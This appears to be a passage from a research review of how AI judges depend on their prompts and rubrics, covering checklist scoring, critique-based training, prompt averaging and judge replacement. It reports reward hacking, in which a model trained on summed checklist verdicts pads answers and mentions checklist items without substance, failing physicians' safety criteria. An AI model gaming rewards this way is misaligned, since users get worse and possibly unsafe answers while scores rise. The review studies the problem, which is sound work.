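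*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is a cleaner test of one part of the template. It kept the wording of the medical criteria, changed how the judge scored them, and trained Qwen3-4B three times with each scoring method. In the table, coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those in the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care.

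| Scoring method during training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| One verdict per criterion, added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| One verdict per group, which passes only if all its criteria do | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that makes it fail | 35.0 | 36.8 |

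Training a model on the sum of separate verdicts for each checklist item raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Training on a single score for the whole checklist, with the same criteria, recovered 38% of the lost appropriateness. Shorter answers recovered almost none of it.

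The researchers attribute the problem to adding up the points, which lets a model make up for a missed decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. Before training the model, they tested this by editing its answers. Mentioning a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing the answer changed it.

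Missing criteria and summed scores could both contribute to the problem. Changing the scoring method recovered less than half of the loss, and every trained model in the table still scored far below the untrained one on appropriateness. Grouping also requires the judge to check several conditions before giving credit, and failing to check them all was the most common error in the earlier study.

The effect varies by subject. When verdicts were added up, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, changing how the judge scored the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The text of the rubric therefore seems to matter more in science than in medicine.

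### Training on the critique itself

A single score rewards or penalises a whole answer, even if only one phrase is wrong. Training on critiques can be more precise, but then the template influences which passages count as good or poor. In *TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer and then listed the answer's good and poor passages. The template required the critique to support every choice. In one summary, GPT-4o marked "200 page unpublished novel" as good and "first time author" as poor.

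A program gives each token $y_t$ a reward $\delta_t$ of +1 if it is in a good passage, −1 if it is in a poor one and 0 if GPT-4o left it unmarked. The basic training step changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$g=\sum_t \delta_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token $y_t$ after reading the question and the text so far. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction that would raise this probability fastest. Tokens in good passages become more likely and those in poor passages less likely.

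In the full method, a mark also affects the tokens before it, and its weight typically shrinks by about 5% with each token of distance. A token 20 places before a poor phrase therefore receives about 36% of the phrase's penalty (0.95²⁰), even if that token was fine.

Suppose an answer contains a true but clumsy sentence. A template that asks only about correctness might leave it unmarked or mark it as good, while one that asks about clarity could score every token in it −1. Training on the feedback would then make the same sentence more likely in one model and less likely in another.

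Wang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o should reason before marking passages. They compared reward models with and without this step. These models learn to write the critiques and mark the passages themselves. On summaries, the version with reasoning won 62% of comparisons and lost 29%. On answers from UltraFeedback, it won 53% and lost 38%. However, it found 22% of the UltraFeedback tokens that should have been marked as poor, compared with 35% without reasoning. If the reward model leaves a faulty passage unmarked, the model trained on its feedback gets no direct penalty for that passage.

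Models trained on marked passages summarised, coded and answered questions better than models trained on one score per answer. This supports using critiques in training, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on the template. Wang and colleagues report that, for summaries, choosing the right passages mattered more than marking as many as possible. With reasoning, GPT-4o marked about 30% of the tokens, and 93% to 96% of its marks were accurate. Marking 70% of the tokens added noise from stylistic or irrelevant words.

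## What makes AI feedback depend less on its prompt?

If several people independently write prompts for the same judgement, some prompts will be slightly harsh and others slightly lenient, so averaging the scores cancels part of the difference, but not an error that all the prompts share.

### Averaging over several prompts

Suppose a judge's score for an essay differs by $b+w+e$ from the score that careful human markers would give. Here $b$ is an error that every prompt shares, $w$ is the extra error from one prompt's wording, and $e$ is the noise in one run. If $w$ and $e$ average zero and have standard deviations $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_e$, then using $m$ prompts and running each $k$ times gives an average score with a typical (root-mean-square) error of

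$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{mk}}.$$

The table uses invented values on a five-point scale, with $\sigma_w=0.4$ and $\sigma_e=0.6$. In the last column, every prompt also makes the judge score long essays half a point too high.

| Scores in the average | Error if the prompts share none | Error if they share 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one run | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| One prompt, eight runs | 0.45 | 0.67 |
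| Eight prompts, one run each | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited prompts | 0 | 0.50 |

Running one prompt eight times costs about the same as running eight differently worded prompts once each, but it reduces only the random variation between runs, not any error caused by the wording. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) scores each answer eight times with the same prompt and picks the answer with the highest average. This is convenient because a single call to the model can return all eight scores.

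Repeated runs also share many of their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs, many designed to mislead judges. The correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. A formula that assumed independent votes typically missed the accuracy of a majority vote by about 8 percentage points, while one that accounted for the correlation missed by less than 1. Juries of different models also fell short of what independent errors would predict, though all the models received the same prompt.

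The small gain for the smallest Qwen3 judge, from 46.3% accuracy with one vote to 48.2% with five, is less informative than the other examples. A judge that is right less than half the time should gain nothing from majority voting, even if its errors are independent.

Some evidence suggests that combining scores from several models reduces the effect of small changes to the prompt. When *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) removed the list of valid scores from a prompt, about 30% of individual scores moved by one point, but the combined scores barely changed. Some of those one-point changes may be ordinary noise, and the edit was small.

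Changing the prompt sometimes does not help. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) tested four prompts on GPT-4o-mini, including a strict one, one with an explicit rubric and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. With all four, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels less than a Qwen judge did, and by a similar margin. The Qwen judge's agreement was 0.72 out of 1. Another prompt might have closed the gap, but averaging the results from these four probably would not have.

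Averaging scores across prompts also makes sense only if the prompts use the same criteria. If half of them define helpfulness to include accuracy and the other half do not, the average blends two criteria into one that nobody chose. Written comments cannot be averaged. A system could keep only the points that recur under several prompts, but it would then discard any good point that only one prompt produced.

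Under a 2026 proposal, researchers would report a judge's quality over a set of independently written prompts instead of one template they picked themselves. Readers could then see whether the judge's agreement with people stays high when the wording varies or depends on a lucky choice of prompt.

### Yes-or-no checks

An AI judge that rates coherence from 1 to 5 has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. *CheckEval* (Lee et al., 2025) replaced such ratings with yes-or-no questions and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. This raised average agreement among 12 judges by 0.45, and the scores correlated strongly with human judgements.

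Part of the gain may come from asking more questions. With ten questions, one changed answer moves the score by a tenth of the scale, whereas a one-point change on a scale from 1 to 5 moves it by a quarter. Rating several narrower qualities separately might bring some of the same benefit.

*ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared grading each criterion with two possible verdicts and with three, the third being partial credit. Agreement between AI judges and people, measured by macro F1 (the average of the $F_1$ scores for each type of verdict), was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity, but having fewer options also makes agreement easier. If all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would score 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three, a difference almost as large as the observed one. Even with two verdicts, the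 AI judges' agreement with people was at least 12 percentage points below the best human agreement.

Checklists do not help every AI judge. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write checklists using six methods and tested them with eight judges. Each judge first assessed every item ten times without a checklist, and the researchers added one only where the verdicts varied. When judges compared pairs of answers, checklists helped significantly in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. When judges rated answers from 1 to 5, checklists made no significant difference in any combination.

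The ratings are a weak test because they cover only 250 answers and the human experts often disagreed. The experts' scores correlated at 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. The best way to write the checklist also varied by judge and task, so a developer would have to test it in each case.

A long checklist can lead an AI to apply its rules inconsistently. Splitting the checklist into separate requests, making the rules clearer or training the model further may reduce this problem. A checklist also covers only what its author thought to include.

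### Who should write the criteria?

*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed criteria with criteria that a model wrote for each task. Five trained annotators compared pairs of responses to 300 writing requests and could call the two responses equal. The table shows how often two judges agreed with the annotators.

| Criteria | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set for all writing | 69% | 65% |
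| A fixed set for each field, such as finance or education | 40% | 59% |
| Five criteria written by a model for each request | 79% | 87% |

The model-written criteria did best with both judges. Using the field-specific criteria, ChatGPT had a match rate of 40%, close to the one-third expected from choosing randomly among three outcomes. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of tasks within each field. For example, a finance rubric that rewards detailed analysis would suit an investment report but not a short notice to customers.

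However, domain experts designed the fixed criteria, so the comparison changes both who wrote the criteria and how specific they are. It does not show that models write better criteria than experts. Experts might have done as well or better if they had written criteria for each request, as physicians did for HealthBench, but that takes much more of their time.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) directly compared criteria written by experts, ordinary users and five language models for the same tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching. The experts' criteria focused on facts and preventing misconceptions, the users' on presentation and ease of use, and the models' on whether the answer followed the immediate instructions.

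Experts, users and models each wrote criteria before seeing an answer and again afterwards. Experts added criteria in response to errors in the answer, and users added them in response to gaps. The models did neither, and their later criteria tended to describe what the answer already contained. A model that writes a rubric after reading a flawed answer may therefore build the flaw into the rubric. Szymanski and colleagues recommend combining criteria from all three sources in stages. Their study compared only the criteria, so it does not show which would lead a judge to the most accurate scores.

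### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Clearer criteria can make judges more consistent without making them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) divided rubrics into short criteria, found the ones that five judges disagreed on most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. On a collection of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the judges' agreement with human experts changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

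As a control, Claude rewrote the same number of other criteria, chosen at random. This barely changed agreement among the judges, but agreement with the experts was slightly higher than after rewriting the disputed criteria (0.516 against 0.494). The difference could be due to chance, since the summaries cover only 20 articles. For medical and everyday conversations, rewriting the disputed criteria had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

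Rewriting an ambiguous criterion can give it the wrong meaning. If the rewrite defines "coherent" as each sentence following from the previous one, judges may apply the criterion more uniformly, even though experts still care about the structure of the whole summary.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that how closely LLM judges agree with people depends on the rubric. On questions about culture with checkable answers, five judges agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with each other. On two subjective rubrics, they agreed only 58% and 66% as well.

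A stable judge can therefore be consistently wrong, and neither repeat runs nor paraphrases will reveal it.

### Choosing a template against human labels

Developers can test several templates on work that people have already scored and keep the one that agrees best with those scores. However, a template can win by luck. Suppose 20 templates are each right 80% of the time and a developer tests them on 50 scored examples. If their errors are independent, the best will seem to be right about 90% of the time, or about 83% with 500 examples. Real templates share many errors, which reduces the exaggeration, but the developer still needs new examples to measure the winner's accuracy.

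*AutoRefine* (2026) builds this precaution into an automatic method for judges of computer code. A judge assesses about 125 labelled code changes, and Claude Opus 4.7 examines each disagreement with the labels and suggests edits to the prompt. Every new reason to fail a piece of code must come with a reason to pass one, so that the judge doesn't gradually become stricter. After at most five rounds, the method uses a separate set of examples to choose which version of the prompt to keep, and a third set to test it.

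The method measures agreement with Scott's $\pi$,

$$\pi=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of verdicts that match the labels and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance. Suppose 80% of the labels are "pass" and a useless judge passes everything. It matches 80% of the labels. But "pass" makes up 90% of the verdicts and labels combined, so $p_e$ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and $\pi$ is −0.11. Choosing a template by plain accuracy could have favoured this judge.

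Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) show what may happen without such a precaution. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, they studied how faithfully models turn lists of facts into sentences. They adjusted the prompt for one judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to match 540 human labels, then tested the final prompt with several judges on 108 new examples. The table shows agreement with people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

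| Judge | The 540 examples used for tuning | 108 new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 |

The other judges' results did not fall in the same way on the new examples, so harder examples alone don't explain DeepSeek's drop. Kochelka and colleagues suspect that the prompt had become too closely fitted to DeepSeek's behaviour on the first set. That is plausible but uncertain, because DeepSeek's exact matches with people fell only from 54.8% to 48.1%, a drop that chance could explain with 108 examples. The measure in the table gives extra weight to large misses, so a few of them could account for much of its fall.

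They also found a bias that overall agreement would have hidden. Some of the facts were deliberately false, and the judges were supposed to check only whether the sentences matched them. DeepSeek scored sentences based on false facts 0.177 points lower than those based on true ones, while Kimi scored them 0.049 lower. Someone using only DeepSeek might have concluded that the models writing the sentences did worse when given false facts. Developers should therefore compare a judge's scores with people's scores separately for each important type of work, such as essays by native speakers and by language learners.

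Human labels can also supply a few scored examples for the prompt. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) added five for each criterion. Agreement with the labels rose by 5 to 12 percentage points for three small judges but did not improve overall for a fourth, whose agreement rose by 44 points on one criterion and fell by 30 on another. The test had only 44 cases, so a gain of 5 points is about two cases.

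### Replacing the judge model

A template that works with one model may not work with its successor. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes such a failure at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers and students. After a provider upgraded the model behind its factual-accuracy check, the pass rate dropped from 97% to 11% in a day. The company investigated and concluded that the answers had not become worse.

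*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) helps explain why the template needs another test. The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores, the prompting strategy for 1.2%, and the interaction between them for 5.6%. This interaction means that a strategy that raises one judge's scores may lower another's or leave them unchanged. These figures measure variation in scores, so they do not show which combination of judge and strategy is most accurate.

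Newer or larger judges are not always better. Yang and colleagues audited four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax as judges on four datasets. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the next size raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and brought a smaller but reliable gain on conversations from Chatbot Arena. No other step in either family brought a statistically reliable gain. On PandaLM, a broader set of answer pairs, the largest Qwen3 judge was slightly less accurate than the smallest. Across all the judges tested, including two other models, a different one came first on each of the three pairwise datasets.

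Two judges with similar accuracy aren't necessarily interchangeable. If both are right on 85% of pairs but make different mistakes, they can disagree on up to 30% of them. The better judges in the audit were also still biased. For example, the latest MiniMax release changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped.

The audit kept its main prompt fixed, so it does not show how much a new template would have helped each judge. In a limited check with other prompts, the stronger judges were more stable, but JudgeSense found no reliable link between a judge's size and its stability.

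Commey recommends keeping a version history of prompts and models and rerunning the same 50 to 200 examples after every change. In one of Commey's tests, Qwen 2.5 7B's acceptable answers fell from 26 out of 30 to 9 after generic rules were added to its prompt. The model was answering questions from documents, not judging, but a well-meant edit to a judge's prompt could make its judgments worse in the same way.

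### How MagicSchool reduced false alarms

MagicSchool uses judges to look for problems such as unsafe replies, excessive praise and factual errors. Because real failures are rare, even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms. If one response in 1,000 is bad and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, there will be about ten false alarms for every real failure.

Rohlfs and colleagues changed 21 evaluators, each of which checks for one type of failure. They chose a judge model for each evaluator and ran some of the judges up to five times, raising an alarm only if every run found a failure. They also made most of the rubrics more lenient. For example, a response originally failed the rubric for excessive praise if it had three phrases of praise in a short span. Under the new version, it failed only if it had at least five and the praise had visibly displaced the educational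 content.

| Result on 2,482 synthetic test cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that reviewers confirmed | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags confirmed) | 0.6% | 48.9% |

This is a large improvement for the people who read the flags, but the company was assessing its own product. Staff used the same test cases to choose the final settings, so the results may be worse on new cases. The two audits also used different methods, since reviewers checked all 88 later flags by hand, whereas fixed rules dismissed some of the earlier ones.

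Precision varies between evaluators. The two that check for malformed or cut-off responses produced 30 of the 43 confirmed flags and had no false alarms. Among the other 19 evaluators, only 13 of 58 flags (22%) were correct. Broken formatting is easier to identify than poor teaching, so overall precision is a poor guide to how well the system judges feedback to students.

Requiring several runs to agree also makes it easier to miss a failure. If a judge detects a particular failure in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, three runs will all detect it 73% of the time, and five runs 59% of the time. The company therefore wrote 570 examples of severe failures, and the final evaluators caught all of them. But the examples were deliberately obvious, and some evaluators were tested on only 12. An evaluator that caught all 12 could still have a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

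The company made the three changes together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. With the rubric unchanged, using three runs instead of one reduced flags by about 40% on average for three evaluators. Five evaluators used a single run in their final form, so their improvement must have come from the rubric or the model. The team's records suggest that the rubric edits mattered most.

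Those edits changed both the wording and the criteria. A response with four phrases of praise could fail under the old rubric but should pass under the new one. The higher precision therefore shows that the flags fit the company's needs better, but it doesn't show that the judges have become less sensitive to paraphrases.

### What a study should report

Yagubyan argues that a judge is a model combined with a prompt, so a study that names only the model has not fully identified its judge. Readers need the following details to repeat a result and assess how much it depends on the prompt.

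| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, including the rubric, examples and output format | Small edits to any part can change the verdicts |
| The exact model version and the dates of the runs | A provider may update a model under the same name |
| Temperature, reasoning effort and number of runs | These affect both the noise and the verdict |
| Repeat agreement | It shows how many changes would occur without any rewording |
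| Results with at least one other wording | They give a first indication of prompt sensitivity |
| The treatment of ties and unreadable replies | A program's default choice can look like a judgement |
| Agreement with people, overall and for each type of work | A stable judge may repeat the same mistake |

Bellibatlu and colleagues also released their complete decision logs, which let other researchers check the calculations. Missing logs can make a result impossible to interpret. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, two judges debated which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But the program counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

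Companies may be unwilling to publish their prompts. MagicSchool treats its rubrics as trade secrets and has released only excerpts, so outsiders cannot repeat its tests. It could still publish how often its evaluators give the same result when run again and how much the results change with a second wording, since neither figure would reveal the rubrics' text.
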